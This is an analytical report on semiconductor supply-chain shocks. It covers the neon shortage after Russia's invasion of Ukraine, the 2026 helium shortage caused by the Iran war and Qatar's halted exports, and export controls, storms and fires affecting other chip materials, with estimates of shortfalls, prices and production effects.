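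South Korea's government and chipmakers made the most accurate forecast of the effect on production. In *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'*, Kim quoted the industry minister, Moon Seung-wook, as saying in March that companies had raised their stocks to three or four times the usual level and had other suppliers. Moon had an obvious interest in calming the public, and the forecast didn't cover the prices chipmakers would pay. Still, Kim's industry sources gave specific reasons for their confidence. They said they had learned from the 2014 price surge and prepared further after Japan restricted exports of chip materials to South Korea.

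Richard Barnett of the market-intelligence firm Supplyframe predicted that new neon production would take nine months to two years to build up. This seems about right for plants built in response to the war. Japan's economy ministry (METI) did not approve a subsidy for Air Liquide to produce neon in Japan until July 2023, according to its *供給確保計画の概要* (2023), and construction takes further time. The forecast mattered less than it seemed to in March 2022, because existing Chinese plants could export more within weeks.

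### Why chip plants kept running

South Korea could have covered much of the gap from stocks alone. Ukraine and Russia supplied 28% of its neon imports in 2021. If both had stopped completely and other suppliers had delivered as usual, a three-month stock would have covered the shortfall for almost 11 months.

In January 2022, before the invasion, the steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC had also begun producing neon at the Gwangyang steelworks in South Korea, as Asia Economy's *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology for Semiconductor Rare Gas* describes. The plant could meet about 16% of national demand, which would have reduced the gap to 12% and made the same stock last about two years.

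SK hynix began using domestic neon in April 2022 and reported that it soon made up 40% of the company's supply. That share is plausible if SK hynix bought nearly all of the plant's output and accounts for about 40% of South Korea's neon use. The company planned to use only domestic neon by 2024, which would have required far more neon than the original plant could produce.

China also had plenty to sell. In May, South Korea bought 17.1 tonnes from China, more than it normally uses in a month and a half. So buyers in South Korea, at least, could get the gas if they paid for it. Some of this neon may have come from steel mills restarting after the Olympics, and some from Chinese stocks or from gas that would otherwise have gone to other countries, but customs records can't show the source.

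The rest of the world is harder to explain. If half the supply of chip-grade neon disappeared, a three-month stock would cover the shortfall for only six months. The JRC found estimates of chipmakers' stocks ranging from one month to twelve, with smaller companies generally holding less. American chipmakers had relied almost entirely on Ukraine for neon, and South Korean data don't show how they replaced it. Lasers needed less neon than in 2014 because of software changes made after the first shortage, so stored neon lasted longer.

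Price changes give a rough estimate of the global shortfall. In 2015, a shortfall of about 15% accompanied a six- to tenfold price increase, which implies a price elasticity of demand between 0.07 and 0.09. If buyers were equally insensitive to price in 2022, the fiftyfold rise from $58 to $2,900 would correspond to a shortfall of 24 to 30%, well below the half that Ukraine had supplied. The estimate is crude because the 15% was a warning to customers, not a measured loss. Panic buying by the chip industry also added to the 2022 shortage. TheElec reported that customers bought in bulk to build up their inventories.

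DeCarlo, Goodman and Riker (2022) modelled the effect of both conflicts on prices and the supply chain. Such a model isolates the war's effect using assumptions about how strongly buyers and other producers respond to prices. These assumptions are hard to check because there have been only two shocks and most contracts are secret.

### The part played by the chip downturn

The slump in chip demand came too late to explain why plants survived the first few months. South Korea's chip exports began to fall in August 2022 and did not grow again until November 2023, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea's semiconductor exports in December 2023 hit a new high* (2024). Chinese neon had already reached its highest reported price in June. Until August, plants must have relied mostly on stocks and other suppliers.

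After that, Samsung and SK hynix ran their plants at lower rates, domestic neon replaced some imports, and companies had large stocks they had bought during the panic. These overlapping causes would all reduce imports and lower the price.

The import figures suggest that the slump was not the only cause. In early 2023, South Korea imported 2.4 tonnes in a month when normal consumption would have been about 10 tonnes. The POSCO plant could supply another 1.7 tonnes. Without stored gas, chipmakers would have had to cut their neon use by 60%, much more than a partial slowdown would explain, so they were probably using their stocks. However, monthly imports are irregular, and no public data show how much gas the companies had left.

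Existing stocks and suppliers kept South Korean plants running for at least five months, but chip demand slumped, so it is impossible to say whether they could have done so for much longer if demand had stayed strong through 2023.

### The neon market in 2026

Neon has no public benchmark price in 2026, but indirect evidence suggests it is not in acute shortage. Chen's August list of chip materials with rising prices includes helium and tungsten hexafluoride but not neon. In March, TechInsights' *Electronic Gases Market to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026) identified helium as the gas causing concern.

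Supply has shifted further towards China. KED Global's *Korea’s heavy dependence on China for raw materials deepens* (2023) reported that China's share of South Korea's neon, krypton and xenon imports rose from 16.7% in 2021 to 68.1% in the first seven months of 2023. This combined share mainly reflects krypton and xenon, because those seven months of imports cost $135.4 million, while neon cost only $16.8 million in all of 2023. China already supplied 60% of South Korea's neon imports in 2021. The vendor's article puts China's share in 2022 at 80 to 100%, although it is unclear whether that refers to neon or to rare gases in general.

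Trade figures for 2026 are also hard to interpret. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) found that the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to all three markets. Helium drove this change, after disruptions in Qatar and a temporary Chinese export ban, so the change is not evidence that East Asian chipmakers have stopped buying Chinese neon.

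An ETNews column on Chinese industrial gases, *제철소가 지탱하고 반도체가 검증하는 중국 산업가스* (2026), points out that Chinese neon still depends on heavy industry. A long slump in Chinese steel could therefore reduce neon supply even if China did not limit exports. The closures of 2021–2022 had that effect while Ukraine was still producing.

New plants in South Korea and Japan offer some protection against a third shortage, as does recycling, but Ukrainian and Russian supply remains limited. Chen reports growing demand for advanced processes and packaging in 2026, so chipmakers could not count on another slump in chip demand to reduce their need for gas.

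## The helium shortage of 2026

The chip slump of late 2022 makes it hard to tell how long plants could have coped without Ukrainian neon. The helium shortage of 2026, by contrast, came during an AI boom, when chipmakers wanted to produce as much as they could. Qatar had supplied about a third of the world's helium, and in March its exports almost stopped. Spot prices doubled and some buyers got half their usual deliveries, but there is no documented case of a chipmaker cutting production for lack of helium.

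### How Qatar's helium stopped

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began on February 28, according to *Qatar LNG export capacity hit 17% after missile strikes on Ras Laffan* (Gaurav, 2026). On March 2, Iranian drones attacked Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar makes liquefied natural gas (LNG) and separates its helium. S&P Global reported that the state company QatarEnergy stopped producing "LNG and associated products", which include helium, that day. Two days later, the company declared force majeure, which excuses a supplier from its contracts when events beyond its control prevent delivery. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. About 200 helium containers were stuck in the region, according to *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026).

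The lasting damage came on March 18 and 19, when missiles hit two of Ras Laffan's 14 LNG trains (production lines that liquefy natural gas) and a plant that converts natural gas into liquid fuels. KeyFacts Energy's *QatarEnergy Update Following the Missile Attacks on Ras Laffan Industrial City* (2026) reprints QatarEnergy's estimate that repairs would take up to five years. Saad al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister and head of QatarEnergy, said in an interview carried by gCaptain that helium output would fall by 14%.

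In June, a source quoted in Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) said the rest of the complex could reach full output within a month. World Oil's *Deadly blast at Qatar's Ras Laffan LNG complex leaves 13 dead* (2026) then reported an explosion that killed 13 people, though QatarEnergy said it could still export as much LNG as before. Late that month, empty LNG tankers were heading back through the strait while American and Iranian officials negotiated. But fighting had resumed by July 10, and in late August Oil & Gas 360's *Qatar loses $24 billion as LNG exports collapse 96%* (2026) reported that very little gas was getting out.

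LNG shipments picked up in September. QatarEnergy sent old tankers through the strait, often with their tracking signals off, and transferred their cargo to ships waiting in the Gulf of Oman. By the end of the month, deliveries had reached about a third of their prewar level, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Ras Laffan LNG* (2026).

There are no comparable public figures for helium. In late October St. John described Qatar's helium exports as severely curtailed, and on November 6 Marketplace reported that about 30% of the world's supply had been cut off since the war began. Qatar usually produces about 30% of the world's helium, so the reported figure is probably based on an assumption that Qatar was exporting none, rather than on a measurement.

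### How much helium was missing

The closure of the strait removed far more helium from the world's supply than the missile damage did, though news reports often treat the two as one. The damage removes about 309.54 million cubic feet (8.8 million cubic metres) a year, or 14% of Qatar's helium exports, according to *Helium under pressure*, published by the Qatar Financial Centre. That implies total exports of about 63 million cubic metres, which matches Goodin's figure for Qatar's output in 2025. The damage alone therefore cut the world's helium supply by about 5%. While Qatar could neither produce nor ship, the world also lost the other 54 million cubic metres a year, a further 29% of its supply.

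The world's surplus of helium before the war could easily have absorbed the missile damage, but not the loss of all Qatari supply. Edison's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* puts annual demand at about 170 million cubic metres and pre-war supply at about 184 million, a surplus of 14 million. Without Qatari helium, supply would be 121 million, 29% below demand.

Other producers made up some of the difference. In April, helium consultant Phil Kornbluth estimated that other sources could eventually replace more than half of the loss, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026). If they replaced half, annual supply would still be about 10% short of demand, and buyers would have to draw on stored helium or use less. The gap must have been wider in the spring, before the extra helium arrived.

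The delay came largely from the containers, which had to travel from the Gulf to wherever someone could fill them. Each costs about $1 million, so there are few spares. Kornbluth expected this period to be the worst of the shortage. It did not begin at once, because containers filled before the war took several weeks to reach Asia. On March 21, three weeks into the war, Kornbluth told Chan that nobody had run out yet.

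Some early estimates were based on a short interruption. Anish Kapadia of the consultancy AKAP Energy thought the world might lose about 11% of its helium supply in 2026, according to Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts*. He assumed the region would lose about 30% of its annual production, or less than four months' output. If Qatar shipped nothing from March to December, the world would lose about 28% of its annual supply.

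### Russia and China restrict exports

Russia imposed temporary export controls on helium in April to protect its own supply, St. John reports. Russia makes about a tenth of the world's helium, so the controls could have cut world supply by at most that much. Sanctions already kept Russian helium out of the United States and the EU, which left buyers in Asia with the most to lose.

China banned helium exports on July 10. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) took this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the supply risks in the Middle East to ease quickly. The direct effect was probably small, because China produced only about 3 million cubic metres in 2025, or 1.6% of the world total, and imports most of the helium it uses. Zafar therefore thought the ban was unlikely to significantly disrupt chipmaking. The ban would matter more if Chinese traders had been re-exporting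 imported gas.

Both measures were meant to be temporary, but it is unclear whether either was still in force in December. St. John mentioned Russia's controls in late October without giving an end date. *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026) found that China was still working to secure enough helium in late August, when it had little reason to let any leave the country.

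The table compares the four losses, using Goodin's production figures and QFC's estimate of the damage.

| Cause | Start (2026) | Helium affected (million cubic metres a year) | Share of world output | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile damage in Qatar | March 18–19 | 9 | 5% | LNG trains due back in 2029 |
| Shutdown and closed strait (rest of Qatar's output) | March 2 | 54 | 29% | Depends on the strait |
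| Russian export controls | April | At most 18 | At most 10% | Unclear |
| Chinese export ban | July 10 | At most 3 | At most 1.6% | Unclear |

### How much East Asia relied on Qatar

The countries that make most of the processors and memory for AI accelerators were also among Qatar's main helium customers. Estimates of their dependence vary:

| Importer | Share of imports | Supplier | Gases counted | Source |
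|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Nearly 88% (2025) | Qatar | All rare gases | Hsiao |
| Taiwan | 69% (2024) | Gulf states | Helium | Industrial Info, citing Barclays |
| South Korea | About 65% | Qatar | Helium | Chan, citing Fitch |
| South Korea | 55% (2025) | Gulf states | Helium | Industrial Info, citing Barclays |
| China | More than half | Qatar | Helium | QFC |

The two South Korean figures must come from different years or use different measures, perhaps value and volume, because Qatar is one of the Gulf states and its share can't be larger than theirs. For Taiwan, the higher figure covers all rare gases and a later year. Taiwan's dependence on Qatar had been rising, so part of the gap between 69% and 88% may be real growth. By any of these figures, Taiwan and South Korea lost more than half of their usual helium supply when Qatar stopped exporting.

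By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more of these gases from the United States than from any other country, according to the customs data in Wang's analysis. This does not prove that American helium had filled the gap. Suppose Taiwan used to buy 88 containers from Qatar, 8 from the United States and 4 from elsewhere. If the Qatari deliveries stopped and nothing else changed, Taiwan's imports would fall from 100 containers to 12, and the United States would supply two thirds of them without sending any more than before.

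There is better evidence that American exports grew. Petroni and Orru report in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that Oxford Economics found US shipments of rare gases, including helium, had risen sharply in the months before late June. The gas company Air Products said in its spring results that it was producing more helium in the United States, drawing on its underground store there and moving some of its large containers. But the United States could hardly have replaced Qatar's supply on its own, because Qatar's 63 million cubic metres are equal to more than three quarters of American production, most of which already had buyers.

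The switch also creates a new dependence on the United States, as Wang (2026) pointed out in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. American helium does not have to pass through Hormuz, but American chipmakers have asked their government to put them first in a shortage. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply-chain specialist at Moody's, was less worried. He told Petroni and Orru that the United States has a huge interest in a stable supply of chips. It buys many chips from Taiwan and South Korea, so withholding helium from those countries would hurt American companies too.

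### What happened to prices

The spot price doubled within about two weeks of the start of the war, according to Kornbluth, whose estimate appears in Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain* and many other reports. The gas vendor WestAir put the increase at 40 to 100%. Containers shipped before the war were still arriving, so prices rose because buyers feared a later shortage, and the doubling can't show how large that shortage eventually was.

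Few buyers paid the spot price. Kornbluth told Chan that spot sales normally make up about 2% of the market and that long-term contracts cover most of the rest. If contract prices had stayed the same, a doubled spot price would have raised the average cost of helium by only 2%.

Contract prices rose for some customers. In March, the American distributor Airgas told one customer that it would add $13.50 per hundred cubic feet, or about $4.80 per cubic metre, to the contracted price, according to a letter described in the Wall Street Journal's *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced it would raise its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July. That is within the 20 to 40% by which the rating agency Fitch thought contract prices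 could rise on renegotiation, according to The Oregon Group, a site for mining investors. Fitch thought spot prices could rise by 50 to 200% in a severe shortage.

Other contracts seem to have changed little. Eduardo Menezes, the chief executive of Air Products, told analysts in the spring that the helium glut before the war had turned into a shortage. According to MarketBeat, he still expected prices to reach their low point around the end of the year, and he warned against building gains from spot sales into forecasts. In July, he reported a 2% "headwind" that was smaller than expected. The word for its cause is garbled in the call transcript but was probably "helium". If so, helium was still holding back the company's results while the spot market was tight, perhaps because older contracts were being replaced at prices set during the glut.

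Helium has no public benchmark price, and reports of its price contain some of the same unit errors as reports of neon prices. For example, fnnews (2026) relayed a warning that helium could return to about $2,000 per "1,000 MCF". MCF already means a thousand cubic feet, so the intended price must be about $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, or about $71 per cubic metre.

Chipmakers would still have bought helium at that price. About a quarter of the world's helium goes to chip companies, according to Quinn-Barabanov, which would be roughly 42 million cubic metres a year. At $71 per cubic metre, that would cost $3 billion, or about half a per cent of the chip industry's 2024 sales of more than $600 billion.

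The price of helium rose much less than the price of neon did in 2015, when neon rose six- to tenfold during a supply loss of about 15%. The helium market started with a surplus and large underground stores. Many helium buyers can also delay or forgo purchases, while neon had few such buyers outside the chip industry.

### Who went short

Allocation gives a better picture of the shortage than prices do, because a supplier with too little helium may deliver only a fixed share of each customer's normal order, whatever the customer is willing to pay. Airgas declared force majeure from March 17, and its letter to one customer offered at most half of that customer's normal monthly amount. WestAir says the limit applied to "some clients", which may well be true, but the letter doesn't show how many. WestAir also says that Airgas gave priority to healthcare.

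Laboratories struggled to get helium. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* describes a research centre whose supplier, Linde, declared force majeure and temporarily could not provide any liquid helium. UConn Health in Connecticut needed about 2,000 litres to cool a second-hand machine for studying molecules. After its supplier also declared force majeure, UConn Health found another source at twice the price. In Japan, laboratories without equipment to recover and reliquefy their helium increasingly had to shut machines down, according to a researcher at the University of Osaka.

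Linde, the world's largest industrial gas company, nevertheless told Petroni and Orru that it was largely insulated from the disruption because it had many sources. Both accounts can be true, because a company with helium from several countries can protect its main customers by cutting off smaller ones, and may lose few sales by doing so.

Kornbluth told Chan that suppliers allocate scarce helium by importance, with chipmaking and medicine first. Chipmakers can also outbid nearly anyone else because their margins are high. But rationing still reached at least one chip plant in the United States, the country that produces the most helium. Polar Semiconductor, a small manufacturer in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted its allocation, according to Marketplace. Polar makes power and sensor chips, not AI accelerators, and it still had two other suppliers.

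### Did chip production fall?

In early March, SK hynix told Reuters that it had varied suppliers and enough stock, and that there was "almost no chance" of the shortage affecting it. In June, by contrast, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, named helium as a bottleneck for AI, second after electricity. He said on a podcast that many people had not realised its effect on semiconductors could be "quite significant".

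The two statements conflict less than they seem to. SK hynix was talking about its own plants, while Tan was talking about what could happen across the whole industry. He gave no figures and didn't say that Intel had lost any production. Both also had an interest in what they said. SK hynix needed to reassure its HBM customers. Intel competes with TSMC for manufacturing orders and has many of its plants in the United States, so doubts about Asian supply could help it.

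Events up to the autumn favoured SK hynix. Hutcheson had seen no measurable effect after ten weeks. In June, TSMC said it didn't expect a significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported that their operations had not suffered. Petroni and Orru concluded that the feared crunch "never materialized". At the end of July, Wang wrote that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had so far avoided broad production disruptions from the helium shortage.

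*Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026), an interview published on the same day as Wang's article, had a much darker outlook. Qatar's exports then stayed low for months longer than most people had expected in June. But in November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Hayes is an expert on helium use, not on chip production, so her statement is only weak evidence against small production cuts, but a long shutdown at a major plant would probably have been in the news.

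Menezes of Air Products attributed the smaller headwind in July to "electronics momentum in Asia". The company's electronics customers there were evidently buying plenty of gas, which is some independent evidence that not many of them had been idling their tools.

### How far to trust the companies

Chipmakers know their helium stocks much better than outsiders do, but they have reasons to sound confident. Admitting to a shortage may worry customers and investors, and it shows gas suppliers how badly the company needs helium. Samsung and SK hynix declined to answer Chan's questions about their inventories. The estimate that they had several months of stock came from Jong-hwan Lee, a professor of semiconductor devices.

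SK hynix gave its assurance only days after Qatar stopped production and about two weeks before the missile strikes, so it could not have known that the disruption would last into the winter. Marketplace was still quoting the assurance in November, eight months later.

The wording often does not rule out small losses. TSMC said in March that it did not anticipate "any significant impact at this time". That statement would still be true if a plant lost 1% of its output. Similarly, Wang's report of no "broad" disruption allows for problems at individual plants.

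Still, these assurances are somewhat credible. The large chipmakers are listed companies, and investors can sue them for hiding a serious loss of production. If TSMC had made a tenth fewer AI processors than it promised, Nvidia and other customers would have had to explain why they could not deliver. South Korean companies gave similar assurances about neon in 2022, and their plants kept running. Helium therefore probably caused no large production cut at the leading chipmakers in the first months of the shortage, but this evidence can't rule out a loss of a few per cent.

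The shortage could cause small losses of output that would not look like a shutdown. A plant might lengthen the cooling steps to use less helium behind each wafer, and so finish fewer wafers a day. It might delay installing new machines to save helium on leak tests, which would reduce output only months later. It might also produce more defective chips after changing its gas supply.

Sales figures are a poor way to find such losses during a boom. If the price of memory chips rose by 50% and the helium shortage cut production by 3%, revenue would still rise by more than 45%. Better evidence would be how many wafers each plant started and finished, how long each wafer took, and what share of the chips worked. Quarterly filings sometimes include shipments or utilisation rates. A filing that named helium as a cause of lower output would be strong evidence of a loss, but one that didn't mention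 helium would be weaker evidence that there was none, because companies only have to disclose losses large enough to matter to investors.

Comparing TSMC's plants in Taiwan and Arizona could separate helium from other causes of delay. Both sites make advanced chips, but Taiwan got most of its rare gases from Qatar, while Arizona is close to American helium supplies. If wafers began to take longer in Taiwan from April but not in Arizona, helium would be a plausible cause. The comparison would have to allow for the Arizona site being newer and still expanding. Outsiders would need production times for each plant and month, which TSMC presumably has.

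### When Qatari helium could return

Kaabi gave a new repair schedule on December 5, according to *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27* (Varghese, 2026). The two damaged LNG trains should restart between the middle and end of 2029. *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (Cabral, 2026) gives the date as mid-2029. The restart is now about three years away, and QatarEnergy had previously expected repairs to take three to five years. The gas-to-liquids plant should be running within weeks. QatarEnergy will keep force majeure on the two trains until the repairs are complete and will extend its other declarations depending on what happens in the strait.

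Kaabi's schedule covers LNG and fuels, so any timetable for helium is an inference. The missile damage cut LNG capacity by 17%, helium by 14%, liquefied petroleum gas by 13% and condensate, a light oil, by about 24%. Because the by-products fell by different percentages from LNG, they may also recover at a different pace. If the lost helium came entirely from the two LNG trains, about 9 million cubic metres a year will be missing until 2029. If some of it depended on the gas-to-liquids plant, that part could return sooner.

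Qatar can supply the other 86% of its helium before these repairs are finished, as long as the undamaged trains are running and the containers have a safe route. Reuters' source thought the undamaged facilities could reach full output in a month, and containers take several more weeks to reach Asia. Helium supplies could therefore recover within a few months of a lasting reopening of the strait, if enough of the containers that moved elsewhere return to Qatar.

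The partial recovery of LNG exports in September is a poor guide to helium exports, because tankers can pump LNG between ships at sea, while helium travels in separate containers that need a crane and can't be delayed for long. In principle, trucks could take the containers overland to a port outside the Gulf. Qatar expects the first train of its North Field East expansion to start producing LNG in the first half of 2027, but any helium from there would be hard to export for the same reasons.

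For chipmakers, whether the strait is open matters more than when the repairs are finished, because the damage alone removes less helium than the world's surplus before the war. Some of Qatar's customers may not come back even when they can, since new supply agreements with Air Products typically run for three to five years, as Menezes said in the spring.

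## Export restrictions, accidents and demand-driven price rises in other materials

War cut off Qatar's helium and much of Ukraine's neon. Other chip materials have run short because a government restricted exports, a storm or fire stopped production, or demand outgrew supply. There is no documented case of these shortages stopping a major chip plant, but a shortage of special glass cloth may be limiting how many AI accelerators companies can package.

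### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

On July 1, 2019, Japan's economy ministry announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist or fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in displays. The rule took effect three days later. Exporters had previously held general licences that lasted up to three years. Each new application could take about 90 days. Japan cited lapses in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. South Korea saw the rule as retaliation for a court ruling that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans for forced labour before 1945.

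Earlier that year, South Korea had bought about 92% of its imported photoresist and 44% of its imported hydrogen fluoride from Japan. The resist controls mainly affected EUV lithography, which Samsung had only just begun to use. The controls on hydrogen fluoride were a more urgent problem because every chip plant needs it. Japan's hydrogen fluoride shipments to South Korea fell from roughly 3,000 tonnes in June to about 480 in July and none in August.

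Japan approved a first shipment of resist in early August, of hydrogen fluoride gas at the end of that month, and of the liquid acid in November. Even if nothing had arrived from Japan between early July and mid-November, South Korea would have lost only about eight weeks' worth of its usual hydrogen fluoride imports. Stocks and other suppliers could cover much of that.

Samsung and SK hynix kept their plants running in 2019. This was easier because the memory chip market was in a slump and both companies had plenty of finished chips to sell. The spot price of memory rose for a few weeks in July and then fell back, but the rise is weak evidence of a materials shortage because a power cut had stopped a large Japanese flash memory plant in June.

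The controls formally lasted until March 2023, when the two governments settled the dispute. By then, South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had dropped sharply, from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020, as Korean companies learned to purify more of it themselves. These companies got much of their raw hydrogen fluoride from China, so South Korea had partly replaced its dependence on Japan with dependence on China. Resists were harder to replace because each has a secret formula tuned to a particular process, and Japan's share of South Korea's resist imports fell much less.

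### China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony

China introduced its controls more gradually. In July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August 1, which gave buyers four weeks to stock up. Exports of both metals fell to zero in August while companies waited for licences, and they resumed in small quantities that autumn. In September 2024 China added antimony, which is used mostly in flame retardants, batteries and ammunition.

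On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States tightened its limits on selling chip tools and HBM to China, the Chinese government imposed an outright ban without notice in its Announcement No. 46. Under its second clause, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials are "not to be permitted in principle", as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) summarises it. The clause also requires stricter checks on graphite.

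Prices outside China rose steeply, though over years rather than weeks. The price of gallium roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Germanium rose from just over $1,000 per kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025. China's licensing rules applied to buyers everywhere, so these increases can't be used to measure the added effect of its ban on exports to the United States.

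The ban mainly threatened power converters and optical links, not AI processors, and buyers found ways around it. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in nearly the whole of the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony, so a large share of the oxides probably came from China.

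In November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, China suspended the second clause until November 27, 2026. Three days before the suspension was to end, the commerce ministry extended it by two months, to January 27, 2027. The first clause, which bans exports of dual-use items to American military users, stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters still need licences under the earlier rules.

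Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade ministry institute, told Global Times, a state newspaper, that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America story, noted that the new date roughly matches the timing of the trade truce between the two countries. American buyers can import the metals for now, but two months is too short to plan around. A buyer who needs a year to qualify a non-Chinese source has reason to continue that work and to stock up before the end of January.

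### Where rare-earth rules reach chip plants

Chip plants need rare earths, a group of 17 metals, although the chips themselves contain very little of them. Yttrium oxide coats the inside of etching machines because plasma wears it away only slowly. Cerium oxide polishes wafers, and magnets made with neodymium move the stages of lithography machines. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export yttrium and six other rare earths. By the end of that year, yttrium oxide cost many times as much in Europe as in China. A plant needs the coating mainly when it replaces worn parts, so a shortage would first delay maintenance and the delivery of new machines.

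In October 2025, China announced a much broader rule, covering foreign goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China would have reviewed exports case by case if they were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, or memory with 256 layers or more. The rule could have affected nearly every advanced chip plant in the world. China suspended it a month later, before most of it took effect.

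A separate dispute with Japan has put Chinese chip packaging at risk. *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026) describes a cut in China's supply of an insulating film used in the circuit boards beneath large processors. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes over 95% of the film, and China can meet less than 5% of its own needs. The reported cut followed Chinese rare-earth curbs, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was retaliation. Ajinomoto might also have had too little film to meet demand during the AI boom.

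### The storm at Spruce Pine and a fire in Japan

Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine an estimated 70 to 90% of the world's high-purity quartz around the town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Both stopped work on September 26, 2024, as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm dropped about 60 cm of rain on the town in a few days, cut off its power and water, and washed out roads and the railway.

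The quartz plants suffered little damage. Sibelco restarted production about two weeks later, and The Quartz Corp followed. If Spruce Pine supplies 80% of the quartz, a complete two-week stop would remove about 11 days of world supply, and a month's stop about 24 days. Producers sell this quartz under private contracts, so there is no public price from which to judge how worried buyers were. No wafer maker is known to have cut output, as would be expected given the stocks along the supply chain. The stoppage was too short to show what a long outage at such a concentrated source would do.

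On August 7, 2025, a fire at the gas maker Kanto Denka's Shibukawa factory in Japan killed one worker and injured another, according to the company's notice that day. The fire broke out in a unit that makes nitrogen trifluoride, the chamber-cleaning gas. It damaged only one of the two production lines, but the authorities suspended operations, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Gas Plant Fire Spurs Fears of Chip Supply Chain Disruption* (2025). The flash memory maker Kioxia, a customer, expected no immediate effect on its production.

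TrendForce relayed reports that the Japanese government planned to make up the loss with more imports from South Korea and that repairs could take months. Kanto Denka Kogyo's *2026年３月期 決算説明会* (2026), a results presentation for the year to March 2026, attributes lower sales volumes of nitrogen trifluoride to the fire. It also reports that the company sold more tungsten hexafluoride, which it makes from nitrogen trifluoride, than the year before, and at higher prices. A worry about tungsten hexafluoride that TrendForce had also relayed therefore proved exaggerated.

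### The tungsten hexafluoride scare of 2026

China put tungsten under export licensing in February 2025. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, it also banned exports of all dual-use items to Japan's military and to anyone whose use of the items might strengthen that military. Chinese exports of tungsten carbide and tungsten powder to Japan were zero from February to April, according to TrendForce's *China’s Tungsten Carbide and Powder Exports to Japan Reportedly Drop to Zero* (2026).

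Japan still received some Chinese tungsten, however. The South China Morning Post reported that Japan's total tungsten imports from China fell 50% in April. Both figures could be right if China kept shipping other forms of the metal, which Japanese companies could turn into powder themselves.

The alarm over tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) came from a claim that Kanto Denka and Central Glass would permanently stop making the gas in July. Together they produce about 2,000 to 2,200 of the 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes made worldwide each year, according to *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (Read, 2026). Losing about a quarter of the supply would have been serious, especially for South Korean memory makers, which TrendForce described as highly dependent on Japanese gas.

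The claim seems to have been exaggerated as it spread. Shi (2026), in *日本停产六氟化钨反转？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, traces it to a Korean trade report that the two companies were preparing to reduce output and had warned customers. English-language reports described this as a permanent halt, and Chinese social media users added a date for the last shipment. When asked about its raw material costs on June 8, Kanto Denka said it could still buy tungsten, also had recycled and non-Chinese sources, and did not expect to become unable to produce. Shi's commentary celebrates China's new leverage over Japan, so Shi had no obvious reason to play down the damage.

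Kanto Denka's forecasts from May also fit poorly with a July shutdown. The company expected its specialty gas sales to rise from ¥29.3 billion in the six months to September to ¥36.1 billion in the following six, with higher volumes as well as higher prices. The forecast doesn't separate tungsten hexafluoride from the other gases, so it could hide a cut in that one product, but the company would probably have had to mention a permanent exit. On July 1, *Targeted cut* (Heinlein, 2026) still said that Japanese producers "are shutting down".

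Kanto Denka Kogyo may also have a way around the controls. It lists tungsten hexafluoride among the products of its factory in Xuancheng, China, and reports that the factory has started selling to Japan. If those sales include tungsten hexafluoride, Chinese tungsten can reach Japanese customers as finished gas even when the powder can't leave China.

### How much the gas price rose

Headlines in June reported that the price had risen by more than 200%. That is true of two quite different comparisons:

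| Price | Level | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports, April 2026 | $150 per kg | Up 204% from March; up 28% from April 2025 |
| 99.999% pure gas in China, June 2026 | 1,670–1,810 yuan (about $250–270) per kg | Up 233% in a year |
| 99.9999% pure gas in China, June 2026 | 2,200–3,000 yuan (about $325–440) per kg | Up over 190% since early April |
| South Korean suppliers' prices for 2026 | Not published | Up 70–90% |

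All the figures come from Read. The jump in export prices mostly reflects an unusually low price in March, perhaps because exporters shipped a lower grade that month. A price of $150 after a 204% rise implies about $49 in March, but Read's percentages put the April 2025 price at about $117. The price increases inside China are better evidence because they are for gas of the same purity.

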